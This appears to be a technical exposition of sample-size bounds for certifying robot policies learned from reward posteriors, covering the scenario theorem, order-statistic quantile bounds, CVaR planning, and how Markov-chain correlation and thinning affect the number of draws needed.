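Published formulas for N are convenient but overshoot. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* uses N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d), which gives 480 for the eight-feature problem. The better of two formulas in Schildbach and colleagues is

N ≥ (1/ε)[ln(1/δ) + √(2(d−1) ln(1/δ)) + d − 1]

and gives 359. A few lines of code can evaluate the binomial sum directly and find 286. The difference matters when every draw requires planning.

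Using more draws than necessary also makes the policy more cautious, because it has to satisfy all of them. With 2,000 independent draws and d = 9, the theorem bounds the violation probability at 0.72%. A hospital that needs only 5% would be accepting a larger t∗ for more protection than it needs. It could use fewer samples, or discard some of the worst ones after seeing them. Discarding increases the number of samples required, because the engineers choose which ones to drop. According to the bound in Schildbach and colleagues, discarding one scenario from the eight-feature problem raises that number at ε = δ = 0.05 from 286 to about 390. The resulting policy must also violate the discarded scenario, or the problem must satisfy a separate monotonicity condition.

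Some hospitals might prefer to fix the tolerance at 0.3 and optimise something else, such as the expected time the patient spends in motion. The program then has only the k feature counts as variables, but it is infeasible if no policy has a loss below 0.3 under every sample. Campi and Garatti assumed that every problem has a solution and remarked that their bound extends to problems that might not. Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, gives a counterexample to that extension and proves a version that needs no feasibility assumption. An infeasible problem can have one more support scenario than a feasible one, so his bound includes one more term. With eight features, the bound has nine terms and again requires 286 draws. The minimise-t version is always feasible because a large enough t satisfies every constraint.

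After solving the program, the engineers may find only two or three support scenarios instead of nine. They can't put the smaller number into the Campi–Garatti formula, which requires a limit on that number that holds for every possible set of draws. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) describes other bounds that do use the observed number, hold for any distribution, and also apply to non-convex problems. In a convex problem, the support scenarios are easy to count because they are usually the ones whose constraints hold with equality at the solution. Finding them in a non-convex problem may require deleting scenarios one at a time and solving the program again after each deletion.

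Non-convex problems arise easily in practice. If the hospital does not want a robot that chooses at random between two lifts, it has to restrict the program to deterministic policies, which do not form a convex set. The limit of k+1 support scenarios then no longer applies, but the engineers can still get a bound by adding up the failure probabilities of all the deterministic policies. The toy robot has two such policies, which requires 72 draws at ε = δ = 0.05. A grid with 81 cells and four actions has 4⁸¹, which requires 2,248. This is many more than 286, but the number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

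### An order statistic for a fixed policy

For a policy fixed in advance, the largest sampled loss is a looser bound than necessary when there are many samples. Brown and Niekum instead sort the sampled losses in ascending order, Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Y_N, and use one below the largest as an upper bound on the α-quantile of the loss, also called the value at risk. The loss exceeds an upper bound on its 95% quantile with probability at most 5%, so an upper bound on the α-quantile is the same as a certificate with ε = 1−α.

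To choose the index j, consider how Y_j could be too low. This happens only if at least j of the N sampled losses fall below the quantile. Each loss does so with probability at most α, so for independent draws Y_j is a valid bound with confidence at least

Σ C(N, i) αⁱ (1−α)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, j−1

The engineers take the smallest j for which this sum is at least 1−δ. With 59 draws and α = 0.95, they have to use the largest loss. With 93 draws they can use the second largest, and with 500 the 17th largest, which is Y₄₈₄.

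These counts match those of the scenario theorem. For a policy fixed beforehand, it takes 286 draws before the eight worst losses can be ignored and the ninth-largest used as a valid bound. Certifying a policy optimised over eight features also takes 286 draws, because in both cases the sampling fails only if fewer than nine draws fall in a region with a probability of at least 5%.

The sum that Brown and Niekum printed runs from i = 1 to j, when it should run from 0 to j−1. They then approximate it with a normal distribution, which gives the index

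j = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1−α)) − ½⌉

where z is the 1−δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for δ = 0.05. With 500 independent draws, this formula selects Y₄₈₃ instead of Y₄₈₄. The actual confidence is 94.4% instead of 95%, which hardly matters. The error is more serious with few draws. With 30 draws, the formula returns the largest loss and claims 95% confidence, but the probability that all 30 losses fall below the 95% quantile is about 21%, so the actual confidence is about 79%. No order statistic of fewer than 59 draws can support the claim. Engineers who reuse the formula should replace it with the exact binomial sum.

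The rule applies only when the engineers choose the policy without looking at the sampled losses. If they compute a policy from 500 rewards and then apply the rule to the same 500, they are testing the policy on the samples it was optimised for. They have to use the larger sample count required for an optimised policy or draw a new set of rewards.

### Average return and conditional value at risk

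Searching directly for the policy with the lowest 95% quantile of loss would be less cautious than the scenario program, which has to satisfy every sample, but minimising a quantile is computationally hard. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, point out that a limit on the violation probability is the same as a limit on value at risk. They cite proofs that optimising under such a limit is NP-hard, so no fast general algorithm is likely to exist. Unless P = NP, no fast general algorithm can guarantee even an approximate answer within a fixed factor of the best one. Brown and colleagues cite a similar result for Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards.

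The problem is hard because the planner must choose which rewards to ignore. With 500 samples and a 5% allowance, it can ignore any 25, and there are about 10⁴² ways to choose them. The set of acceptable policies is also not convex. For example, one policy might fail on 5% of the rewards and another on a different 5%, while a mixture of the two fails on all 10%.

Brown and colleagues avoid this in BROIL by using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst 1−α of cases. With 500 samples and α = 0.95, it is the average over the 25 rewards under which the policy does worst. Unlike the quantile, it depends on how bad these outcomes are. BROIL chooses the policy that maximises

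λ × (average return) + (1−λ) × CVaR_α

The user sets the weight λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, BROIL maximises the average return, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. Planning only for the worst cases is too cautious, and including the average counteracts this. The user can also replace the return with the return relative to the demonstrator's, which measures regret against the demonstrator's performance rather than the best possible policy's.

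CVaR is easier to optimise than the quantile because of an identity that turns it into a maximum over one extra variable σ:

CVaR_α = max over σ of { σ − [1/((1−α)N)] Σᵢ max(0, σ − ψᵢ) }

Here ψᵢ is the policy's return under the i-th sampled reward. Each term in the sum is the amount by which that return falls short of σ, and the best σ is essentially the value at risk. Since ψᵢ is linear in the occupancies, optimizing the objective is a linear program with the same flow equations as before. Solving it finds the worst 25 rewards without searching through the possible sets of 25.

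Knowing the true CVaR of the policy's return over the whole posterior would give the engineers a safety bound, because a return with a 95% CVaR of −2.4 falls below −2.4 with probability at most 5%. But BROIL maximises an estimate, a method called sample average approximation, and the scenario theorem does not apply to this method. The theorem covers programs whose solution satisfies every sampled constraint and depends on at most d of them. BROIL allows its policy to fall below σ on some samples, and removing any of those samples changes the average it optimises. With λ above zero, all 500 samples contribute to the objective.

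The estimate also tends to be too optimistic. For any one policy, the sampled CVaR is on average at least as high as the true CVaR, because σ is chosen to fit the samples. The planner then picks the policy with the highest estimated objective, which tends to favour policies whose estimates are too high. Theorems about sample average approximation can bound this error, but they apply to the accuracy of an average and usually require limits on how much the return can vary. They do not show that 286 samples are enough to certify BROIL's reported CVaR. The engineers can still certify a BROIL policy by fixing it and then computing its losses on at least 59 new independent draws.

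## How correlated samples weaken the bound for a policy fixed in advance

The 59 draws that certify a fixed policy at ε = δ = 0.05 must be independent. Draws from a Markov chain are generally correlated, so certification may need far more of them, depending on how quickly the dependence between draws decays along the chain.

### The chance of missing the violating set

The violating set contains the reward functions under which the policy's loss exceeds its bound, and the safe set contains all the others. The engineers certify the policy if all N draws fall in the safe set. They make a mistake only if the violating set has posterior probability above ε and none of the chain's N draws falls in it.

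The same event matters when the bound is the largest sampled loss. That bound is too low only if the chain misses every reward whose loss is at or above the (1−ε)-quantile. Together, these rewards have a posterior probability of at least ε.

Independent draws miss a set of probability ε with probability (1−ε)^N. Correlated draws can miss it for much longer.

### An exact calculation for the refresh chain

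The refresh chain is simple enough to work out by hand. At each step it repeats its last draw with probability ρ and otherwise draws a new, independent sample from the posterior. The repeats resemble those of a Metropolis–Hastings sampler that rejects most of its proposals.

Suppose the first draw comes from the posterior, so it is safe with probability 1−ε. If the current draw is safe, the next one is unsafe only if the chain refreshes and the fresh draw lands in the violating set, which happens with probability (1−ρ)ε. The chance that all N draws are safe is therefore

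(1−ε)(1−(1−ρ)ε)^(N−1)

With ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.95 × 0.995^(N−1). For 59 draws it equals 71%, compared with 5% for independent draws. The engineers need 589 draws to bring it down to 5%.

On average, only about seven of 59 draws from this chain are fresh, and the rest are repeats. If all 59 are safe, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that the violation probability is below about 42%.

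A longer run helps, but the certificate is still much weaker than it would be with the same number of independent draws. After 500 safe draws, the limit is 5.9%, compared with 0.6% for independent draws. The toy robot's slow lift, which has a violation probability of 4.6%, would pass all 500 tests about 10% of the time. With independent draws, the chance would be less than one in ten billion.

### A bound for every reversible chain

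A similar formula limits the chance of a miss for any reversible chain that starts from the posterior. A chain is reversible if, once its draws follow the posterior, it moves from R to R′ as often as from R′ to R. Metropolis–Hastings samplers with a fixed proposal rule have this property. If g is the spectral gap, then

probability that all N draws are safe ≤ (1−ε)(1−gε)^(N−1)

The proof treats the chain as an operator K on functions of the reward. The value of Kh at R is the average of h over the next draw when the current draw is R. The inner product ⟨f, h⟩ is the posterior average of f × h, and ⟨h, h⟩ is the squared length of h. K leaves constant functions unchanged, so they have eigenvalue 1. Every other eigenvalue has absolute value at most 1−g, by the definition of g.

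1. **Restrict the operator to the safe set.** Let S be the safe set, and let 1_S be the function that equals 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Define K_S by K_S h = 1_S × K(1_S × h), which keeps only the moves that start and end in S. The chance that all N draws are safe is ⟨1_S, K_S^(N−1) 1_S⟩.
2. **Split a function into two parts.** Take any h that is zero outside S and has length 1. Write it as its posterior average c plus a remainder r that averages to zero. The squared length of r is 1−c², and |⟨r, Kr⟩| is at most (1−g)(1−c²). Since K leaves the constant part unchanged, |⟨h, Kh⟩| is at most c² + (1−g)(1−c²), which equals 1−g(1−c²).
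3. **Use the violating set.** Because h is zero on a set of probability ε, it cannot be constant. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives c² ≤ 1−ε, so |⟨h, Kh⟩| ≤ 1−gε.
4. **Turn this into a bound on the norm.** The norm of K_S is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a function. For a reversible chain K_S is self-adjoint, the operator equivalent of a symmetric matrix, so its norm is the largest possible value of |⟨h, Kh⟩| in step 3. The norm is therefore at most 1−gε.
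5. **Iterate.** Applying K_S a total of N−1 times multiplies the length of 1_S by at most (1−gε)^(N−1). The squared length of 1_S is 1−ε, so another use of Cauchy–Schwarz gives the bound.

The refresh chain attains this bound. It multiplies every function with average zero by ρ, so all its eigenvalues other than the leading 1 equal ρ, and g = 1−ρ. With this g, the bound equals the probability calculated above. No rule that uses only g and ε can therefore guarantee a smaller chance of a miss for all reversible chains.

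Solving for N shows how the required number of draws grows. With δ = 0.05:

| Spectral gap g | Draws for ε = 0.05 | Draws for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent draws) | 59 | 299 |
| 0.5 | 118 | 597 |
| 0.1 | 589 | 2,986 |
| 0.01 | 5,889 | 29,857 |

The count is roughly the independent-sample count divided by g.

Negative eigenvalues reduce g but do not weaken the bound here, which can be shown by replacing h with its absolute value in the third step. *Linear Cotype Bounds for Nonlinear Spectral Gaps of Scalar Expanders* (2026) uses this trick for random walks on graphs.

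An extreme case is a chain that always switches between two equally probable reward functions. It has an eigenvalue of −1, so g = 0 and the bound is useless, even though any two successive draws include both reward functions. The bound still holds if we replace g with one minus the largest eigenvalue below 1, ignoring negative eigenvalues.

### Where the bound comes from

Computer scientists proved most versions of this bound for random walks on expanders, which are graphs with few connections per vertex on which a random walk still mixes quickly. They replace independent random choices with such walks to save random bits, so they also need to know how long a walk can miss a set.

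Richelson and Roy (2022), in *Analyzing Ta-Shma's Code via the Expander Mixing Lemma*, give the same formula in different notation. They prove it by induction on the length of the walk, splitting the walk in the middle and bounding the correlation between the halves. *Elfs, transducers and quantum walks* (2026) uses the norm bound from the fourth step, with m/n as the probability of a set of m vertices out of n.

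These results concern regular graphs, where every vertex is equally probable in the long run. Reward posteriors are not uniform, but the proof above does not need them to be. *Expanders* (2018) credits Mossel and colleagues with a result for connected graphs in general, where the long-run probabilities can differ. The abstract of *Non-interactive correlation distillation, inhomogeneous Markov chains, and the reverse Bonami-Beckner inequality* describes their theorem as generalising earlier bounds.

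*Upper Tail Estimates with Combinatorial Proofs* (2014) gives an older version of the bound, (μ+λ)^ℓ for a walk of ℓ steps, where μ is the probability of the safe set and λ is 1−g. This version is too weak for most reward samplers. For the refresh chain with ρ = 0.9, μ+λ is 0.95 + 0.9 = 1.85, so the bound is above 1 and gives no information. It helps only when g is greater than 1−ε, and the draws are then already almost independent.

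### Why a particular chain may need fewer draws

The gap measures how quickly a chain's slowest-decaying correlations die out, which may have little to do with the violating set. *Stationary hitting times on vertex-transitive graphs* (Berestycki, Hermon and Teyssier, 2026) studies how long a reversible chain takes to reach a given set, refining a theorem by Aldous and Brown.

If a chain has avoided the violating set for a long time, its position settles into what is called the quasi-stationary distribution. Let τ be the average number of steps it then takes to reach the violating set. In discrete time, the Aldous–Brown upper bound becomes

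probability that all N draws are safe ≤ (1−ε)(1−1/τ)^(N−1)

The spectral-gap bound follows from this one because τ is at most 1/(gε). For the refresh chain, τ equals 1/(gε), which is 200 when ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. For other chains, τ can be much smaller.

Consider a sampler that walks along a line of 100 equally probable reward functions. Each step is equally likely to go one place left or right, and the sampler stays put if the step would take it off the end. Suppose the policy violates its bound at the last five reward functions. The spectral gap is about 0.0005, so the spectral-gap bound requires about 119,000 draws at δ = 0.05. But τ is about 7,400 steps, well below the upper limit of 40,500 implied by the gap, so the Aldous–Brown bound requires only about 21,800 draws. An exact calculation shows that about 20,250 draws are needed.

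Even the exact count is more than 300 times the independent-sample count because the walk moves slowly. With 59 draws, the walk would miss the violating set about 89% of the time.

The help from a favourable violating set is also limited. *Approximating the Expansion Profile and Almost Optimal Local Graph Clustering* (2012) proves that a walk starting at a random point of a set S stays there for t steps with probability at least (1−φ(S)/2)^t. The walk is lazy (it stays put half the time), and φ(S)/2 is its chance of leaving S in a single step. If S is the set of safe rewards and the chain rarely steps from it to a violating reward, a short run is likely to miss the violating set.

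Engineers can rarely use these sharper results for a certificate. They would need to know where the violating set is to calculate τ or the chance of leaving the safe set, and they cannot learn that from a run without violations.

### Allowing some violations

Requiring every draw to be safe can reject good policies. With 589 draws from the refresh chain, a policy whose true violation probability is 1% would fail about 45% of the time. The engineers could instead allow a small share of violations, but they would then need a bound on how far the observed share can fall below the true violation probability. Brown and Niekum allow violations in this way when they ignore the worst few sampled losses. Concentration inequalities provide such bounds, and the best-known ones for independent draws are the Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds.

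For finite reversible chains, León and Perron (2004), in *Optimal Hoeffding bounds for discrete reversible Markov chains*, prove that the observed share falls below the true one by at least u with probability at most

exp(−2Nu²(1−λ)/(1+λ))

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue below 1, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Independent draws have λ = 0, which gives Hoeffding's original bound. For the refresh chain with ρ = 0.9, the formula gives a requirement of 19 times as many draws as independent sampling.

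This factor is larger than the factor of ten for a run without violations. The chance of a miss depends on how many fresh draws the chain makes, but the observed share of violations also depends on how often the chain repeats each draw. A single violating reward might appear once or thirty times, which makes the share more variable.

León and Perron's proof compares an arbitrary reversible chain with a refresh chain that has the same λ, and then with a two-state chain. They also give a longer formula that accounts for how rare violations are, and its exponential rate is the best possible for the two-state chain.

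Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, covers continuous spaces of rewards. His bound also uses the variance V of the quantity being averaged, which is small when violations are rare. For a deviation of u in one direction, it is

exp(−Nu²γ/(4V + 10uC))

where γ is 1−λ, without the adjustment for negative eigenvalues, and C is the largest possible distance of a single observation from the average. The proof in the 2015 journal version was incomplete. Paulin's corrected theorem requires an even number of draws when the space of rewards is infinite.

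Chung, Lam and colleagues (2012) give two bounds in *Chernoff-Hoeffding Bounds for Markov Chains*. One uses the spectral gap, and the other uses the mixing time, which is the number of steps the chain needs to get close to the posterior from any starting point. Both bounds contain an unspecified constant c, so engineers cannot calculate a certificate from the published statements alone.

To compare these bounds, suppose the engineers accept a policy if at most 2.5% of the draws violate its loss bound, and want to claim that the violation probability is at most 5%. With δ = 0.05 and the refresh chain at ρ = 0.9, they need approximately the following numbers of draws:

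| Bound | Draws |
|---|---|
| León and Perron, longer formula | 6,400 |
| Paulin | 20,500 |
| León and Perron, simple formula | 45,500 |
| Chung and colleagues, spectral gap | 86,300 if c = 1 |
| Chung and colleagues, mixing time | 345,000 if c = 1 |

León and Perron's longer formula would require 375 draws if they were independent. The chain is the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the proofs. Chung and colleagues show that their bound's dependence on the mixing time is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constants matter a great deal for a certificate.

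### What the engineers have to check

These calculations all assume that the first draw comes from the posterior. If it comes from a different distribution, the chance of a miss can increase by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. The engineers have to subtract this distance from δ before they calculate N.

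Paulin gives a way to bound it for a reversible chain. If the chain starts at a single reward function with posterior probability p, then after n steps the distance is at most

½(1−g)ⁿ√(1/p − 1)

Suppose p is one in a million and g is 0.1. A burn-in of 103 steps brings the distance below 0.01, which leaves 0.04 of the original δ = 0.05. The refresh chain then needs 633 draws after burn-in instead of 589. If g is 0.01, the burn-in must be about 1,080 steps, more than either Brown and Niekum or Brown and colleagues used. In a continuous space, a single starting point has probability zero, so this formula gives no finite bound.

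A sampler that updates the weights one at a time in a fixed order is usually not reversible, even if each update is. The proof of the miss bound still works for such a chain if g is defined as one minus the largest factor by which K can multiply the norm of a function with average zero. But Chung and colleagues show that this version of the gap can be zero even for a chain that mixes quickly, so they also prove a bound based on the mixing time.

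Paulin's solution for non-reversible chains is the pseudo spectral gap. For each k, he combines k steps of the chain with k steps of its time reversal and divides the spectral gap of the combined chain by k. The pseudo spectral gap is the largest result over all k. His concentration inequality for non-reversible chains has the same general form, with weaker constants.

These theorems do not cover a sampler that keeps adjusting its step size, like that of Trinh and colleagues, because its transition rule changes during the run. The engineers can fix the step size after burn-in and use only the later draws.

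The hardest requirement to meet is a trustworthy lower limit on the gap, g. Engineers rarely know a reward sampler's gap, and a chain that has missed part of the posterior can make the gap look larger than it is. If they assume g = 0.1 when it is really 0.01, they will stop after 589 draws, and the worst-case chance of a miss will be about 71% instead of 5%.

As with independent draws, the engineers must not optimise the policy on the draws that test it, because the proof treats the violating set as fixed. Policies optimised on dependent draws need separate theorems. *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Optimization with Dependent Data* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) proves such theorems for policies that optimise an average.

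## Thinning the chain when the policy is chosen from the same samples

A sample of 589 draws from the refresh chain is enough to certify a policy fixed in advance. But it contains about 60 fresh reward functions on average, and certifying a policy optimised over eight features requires 286 independent ones. An ordinary sampler does not separate its output into fresh draws and repeats, so the engineers cannot run it until they have counted 286. They can thin the chain, keeping only draws far enough apart to be almost independent.

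### Why the fixed-policy argument fails

The miss bound for correlated draws applies to a single violating set fixed before the chain runs, but an optimised policy's violating set depends on the draws. The planner looks for a policy that passes under every draw, so the violating set tends to lie in regions the chain has not visited.

When the same samples are used to choose and test a policy, the Campi–Garatti theorem treats every draw other than the support scenarios as an independent test of the policy. But in a Markov chain, the draws next to a support scenario are not independent of it.

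Suppose the toy robot's chain moves in steps of 0.01 and its largest value of m is 0.70, which is a support scenario. The draws just before and after it can only be 0.69 or 0.70. The policy's loss is lower at 0.69 than at 0.70, so the policy automatically passes the test at both draws. The engineers learn almost nothing from these draws about values of m above 0.70, but the proof for independent draws would count each one as a separate test that could have been above 0.70.

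### The total variation argument

Suppose the engineers keep m draws, spaced a steps apart, and discard the rest. The mixing coefficient D(a) is the total variation distance between the posterior and the distribution of the chain's position a steps from now, averaged over current positions drawn from the posterior. If the first kept draw follows the posterior, the joint distribution of the kept draws differs from that of m independent draws by at most (m−1)D(a):

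1. Consider a list of m rewards in which the first j come from the thinned chain and the rest are independent draws from the posterior. For j = 1 the whole list is independent, and for j = m it is the thinned chain.
2. The lists for j and j+1 differ only in the source of reward number j+1. It comes either from the posterior or from the chain, a steps after the previous kept draw. This changes the joint distribution by at most D(a), because the later rewards are independent in both lists.
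3. Getting from j = 1 to j = m takes m−1 such changes, so the total difference is at most (m−1)D(a).

If the first kept draw does not follow the posterior exactly, the engineers add the burn-in error b, the total variation distance between that draw's distribution and the posterior.

Some lists of m rewards lead the planner to certify a policy whose violation probability is above ε. With independent draws, the probability of getting such a list is at most δ. Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can change, so with the thinned chain

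failure probability ≤ δ + (m−1)D(a) + b

The argument does not depend on how the planner turns the list into a policy, so it also works for deterministic policies, programs that discard some scenarios, and bounds that use the observed number of support scenarios.

Zheng and Proutiere (2024) use the same idea in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* and call it the blocking technique. They take their theorem from Yu (1994) and trace the technique back to Bernstein in 1927. Yu's version divides a sequence into alternating blocks, discards every second block, and compares the rest with independent blocks. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) outlines a different proof, called Berbee's coupling. It constructs independent copies of the blocks that match the real ones except with a small probability, which is again the number of blocks times a mixing coefficient.

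If the refresh chain refreshes at least once between every two consecutive kept draws, the kept draws are exactly independent. The probability that a gap of *a* steps contains no refresh is ρᵃ, so D(*a*) = ρᵃ for a continuous posterior.

### What the spacing costs

With ρ = 0.9 and m = 286, a spacing of 98 steps adds 285 × 0.9⁹⁸, or slightly less than 0.01, to the failure probability, which rises from 0.05 to just under 0.06. The run takes about 28,000 steps after burn-in. To bring the total below 0.05, the engineers can keep 294 draws at the same spacing, which takes about 28,700 steps. Lengthening the spacing by only 22 steps makes the added term ten times smaller.

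For most chains the engineers do not know D(a) and have to bound it. Averaging Paulin's burn-in formula over all starting points gives, for a reversible chain on n reward functions with spectral gap g,

D(a) ≤ ½(1−g)ᵃ√(n−1)

The table gives the spacing that adds at most 0.01 for 286 kept draws.

| Chain | Spacing | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh chain, ρ = 0.9 | 98 | 28,000 |
| Any reversible chain on a million rewards, g = 0.1 | 157 | 45,000 |
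| Refresh chain, ρ = 0.99 | 1,021 | 291,000 |
| Random walk on a line of 100 rewards | 19,900 | 5.7 million |

The last row shows the slow walk that needed about 20,250 draws to certify a fixed policy. Optimising the policy over eight features and thinning the chain requires about 280 times as many draws.

In a continuous space, the spacing depends on a constant C as well as the gap. Zheng and Proutiere use the bound D(a) ≤ Cλᵃ, which holds for a geometrically ergodic chain, meaning one that approaches the posterior at an exponential rate. C is usually unknown, but the spacing grows only logarithmically with it. With λ = 0.9, increasing C from 1 to 1,000 raises the spacing from 98 to 163.

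Published spacings are much shorter. Brown and Niekum kept about 495 draws, 20 steps apart. For a refresh chain, that spacing would add at most 0.01 only if ρ were 0.58 or less.

Thinning based on the total variation argument can also take far more steps than a chain needs. With the refresh chain, the engineers could solve the program using every draw, because repeats add no constraints and the fresh draws are independent. About 2,900 consecutive draws would be enough for ε = δ = 0.05. Thinning takes ten times as many because a single gap without a refresh counts as a complete failure in the argument, even though one repeated reward among 286 leaves 285 good ones. But using every draw in this way depends on knowing exactly how the refresh chain works.

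### Thinning and averages

Statisticians often advise against thinning. Geyer showed in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (1992) that, for a reversible chain, thinning a run makes its averages less accurate. Link and Eaton reached a similar conclusion in *On thinning of chains in MCMC* (2012) and recommended thinning mainly when computer memory or processing time is limited. Wang and colleagues object to wasting draws in the same way by running many chains and keeping only the last draw of each.

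In the refresh chain with ρ = 0.9, 28,000 consecutive draws estimate an average about as precisely as 1,470 independent draws. The 286 draws kept after thinning are equivalent to only 286 independent draws, so thinning discards about four fifths of the information.

This advice is right for averages and does not conflict with thinning for a certificate, because the Campi–Garatti theorem does not use an average. The theorem gives no bound for the 28,000 correlated draws, but discarding most of them leaves a sample to which it applies, with a known addition to δ. Where a theorem for correlated draws exists, the engineers should use it instead. For a fixed policy, for example, thinning the refresh chain to 59 draws takes about 4,800 steps and gives a failure probability of nearly 0.06, whereas the miss bound gives 0.05 with 589 draws.

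Thinning can still make averages more efficient when using a draw takes longer than producing one, as Owen showed in *Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler* (2017). If evaluating a draw takes ten times as long as a chain step, keeping every 17th draw of the refresh chain cuts the computing time for an average of given accuracy by a factor of about 5.5. With reward samplers, producing a draw usually takes longer than using it, because a chain step requires planning, while finding a policy's loss takes only a dot product.

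### Solving with every draw

After 28,000 steps, the engineers may be reluctant to plan with only 286 rewards. They could impose all 28,000 as constraints. The resulting policy would also pass on the 286 kept draws, but the certificate for those draws may not cover it.

The certificate covers only the policy that is optimal for the 286 kept draws, so it does not extend to a policy chosen using the discarded draws as well. Many other policies also satisfy the constraints on the kept draws, and some of them can have a high violation probability. The discarded draws influence which of these policies the planner chooses, and the theorem does not bound the violation probability of that policy.

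This problem does not arise if the policy is fixed and the planner chooses only the loss bound. Adding draws can raise the largest sampled loss but never lower it, and a higher bound is harder to violate. But an optimised policy can change in any direction as constraints are added, so satisfying more of them does not guarantee a lower violation probability.

To use every draw, the engineers need a uniform bound, which shows that, with high probability, every policy that passes on the kept draws has a violation probability of at most ε. For the 4⁸¹ deterministic policies of the 81-cell grid, adding up their failure probabilities gives such a bound with 2,248 independent draws. With that many draws, the refresh chain with ρ = 0.9 requires a spacing of 117 and a run of about 263,000 steps.

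There are infinitely many randomized policies, so the engineers cannot add up their failure probabilities. The standard solution uses the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of passes and failures the policies can produce on a set of rewards. With eight features, the VC dimension is at most nine, and a classical bound then requires about 4,300 independent draws instead of 286. Getting that many draws by thinning the refresh chain takes about 530,000 steps.

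Yu's blocks let the engineers use most of their draws with much less computation. Suppose they keep blocks of 200 consecutive draws and treat each block as one scenario. A policy passes a scenario only if it passes on all 200 rewards. The program is still convex with nine variables, so at most nine blocks are support scenarios. By the miss bound, a policy with a violation probability above 5% fails on a new block from the refresh chain with probability at least 65%. To show that the chosen policy's violation probability is at most 5%, the engineers therefore only have to show that it fails on a new block with probability below 65%. By the Campi–Garatti formula, 19 independent blocks are enough for this.

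With 72 steps between the end of each block and the start of the next, the total failure probability is about 0.044. The run takes about 5,100 draws, less than a fifth of the number needed when single draws are kept. The method works for any reversible chain, but the engineers need trustworthy bounds on both g and D(a).

### Theorems for dependent draws

*Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) makes the much stronger claim in its abstract that the classical VC-dimension bounds hold unchanged for dependent data, which would make thinning unnecessary. According to the abstract, the results also give the number of samples needed for scenario programs with dependent constraints.

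This cannot be true of the violation probability for every dependent sequence. For example, a refresh chain with ρ = 1 repeats its first draw forever. A policy that violates its bound on half of the posterior then passes every test with probability one half, however long the chain runs. The bounds for independent draws would put that probability close to zero. Engineers should not use the result to certify a policy unless they can show that the result's assumptions and definition of risk fit their problem.

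*Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment* (Shukla, Zhang and Xie, 2024) extends scenario theory to scenarios drawn from different distributions, as when the uncertainty in a power system changes over time. The draws must still be independent, so the paper's bounds do not cover a Markov chain.

Uniform bounds exist for some dependent sequences. Maurer (2023), in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, gives one for stationary processes that satisfy a mixing condition stricter than a small D(a). *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) covers Markov chains whose update rule is contractive, meaning it brings nearby points closer together. A Metropolis–Hastings update is generally not contractive, because it can accept a move from one reward function and reject the same move from a nearby one.

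### Thinning in conformal prediction

Zheng and Proutiere study the drawbacks of thinning in conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's single prediction into a range. The method measures the model's errors on n calibration points and uses a high quantile of those errors to set the range's width. If the data are independent, the range contains the next value with at least the chosen probability, called the coverage.

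For data from a Markov chain, they first prove that coverage falls short of its target by at most order √(t ln(n)/n), where t is the mixing time. They then keep only every K-th calibration point. If the chain starts from its long-run distribution, the blocking technique shows that the shortfall is at most 2(n/K)D(K). Increasing K reduces this bound but leaves fewer points to estimate the quantile, which can make the range unnecessarily wide. The best K is of order t ln(n), which reduces the shortfall to order t/(n ln(n)).

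For 28,000 steps of the refresh chain with ρ = 0.9, their formula gives a spacing of 127, close to the 98 needed for the certificate. However, their guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, while a certificate also limits the chance of an unlucky sample.

Thinning made less difference in Zheng and Proutiere's experiments than in their proofs. On a random walk around a circle of 20 points, the thinned method had higher coverage than the unthinned one, but both approached the target as n grew. On exchange rates and electricity prices, the two performed almost equally well. When they applied their first proof to the thinned data, they found no improvement, so much of the theoretical gain comes from the change of proof.

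They also show how to estimate the best spacing from training data when the chain has finitely many states. The estimate's error depends on the probability of the rarest state. On a grid of a million reward functions, that probability is at most one in a million, so their error bound would be useful only after many millions of steps.

### Sampled dynamics as scenarios

Control engineers have already used Markov chain draws as scenarios. *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States* (Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues, 2023) plans for a system whose dynamics are unknown and whose state cannot be observed directly. Its sampler, particle Gibbs, alternates between drawing a possible history of the state and drawing the parameters of the dynamics. Each scenario combines a sampled history and its parameters with random future noise, and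 the planner looks for a sequence of control inputs that satisfies the constraints in every scenario.

Their theorems formally assume that the scenarios are independent. To justify this assumption, they drew 10,000 samples and plotted the autocorrelation (the correlation between draws a given number of steps apart) of 16 quantities. The autocorrelation had decayed substantially after 50 steps, so they kept every 50th draw and planned with 200 scenarios. The planner found a solution in 81 of 100 runs. On average, they certified with 99% confidence that the probability of violating the constraints was at most 11%. The real system violated them in four of the 81 runs, or about 5%.

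An autocorrelation plot is weak evidence for a confidence level of 99%. A refresh chain with ρ = 0.9 has an autocorrelation of 0.005 after 50 steps, which would look like zero on most plots. But 199 × 0.005 is about 1, so the total variation argument would give no certificate. Adding at most 0.001 to the δ of 0.01 would require a spacing of 116 steps. In practice, a spacing of 50 would do little harm for the refresh chain, since only about one of the 200 scenarios would be a repeat. There is no such calculation for particle Gibbs, and an autocorrelation plot cannot substitute for one.

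Thinning did make sense computationally. Generating the scenarios took 15 minutes on average, while computing the control inputs and their guarantee took almost four and a half hours. Owen recommends thinning when using a scenario takes much longer than drawing it, as it did here.

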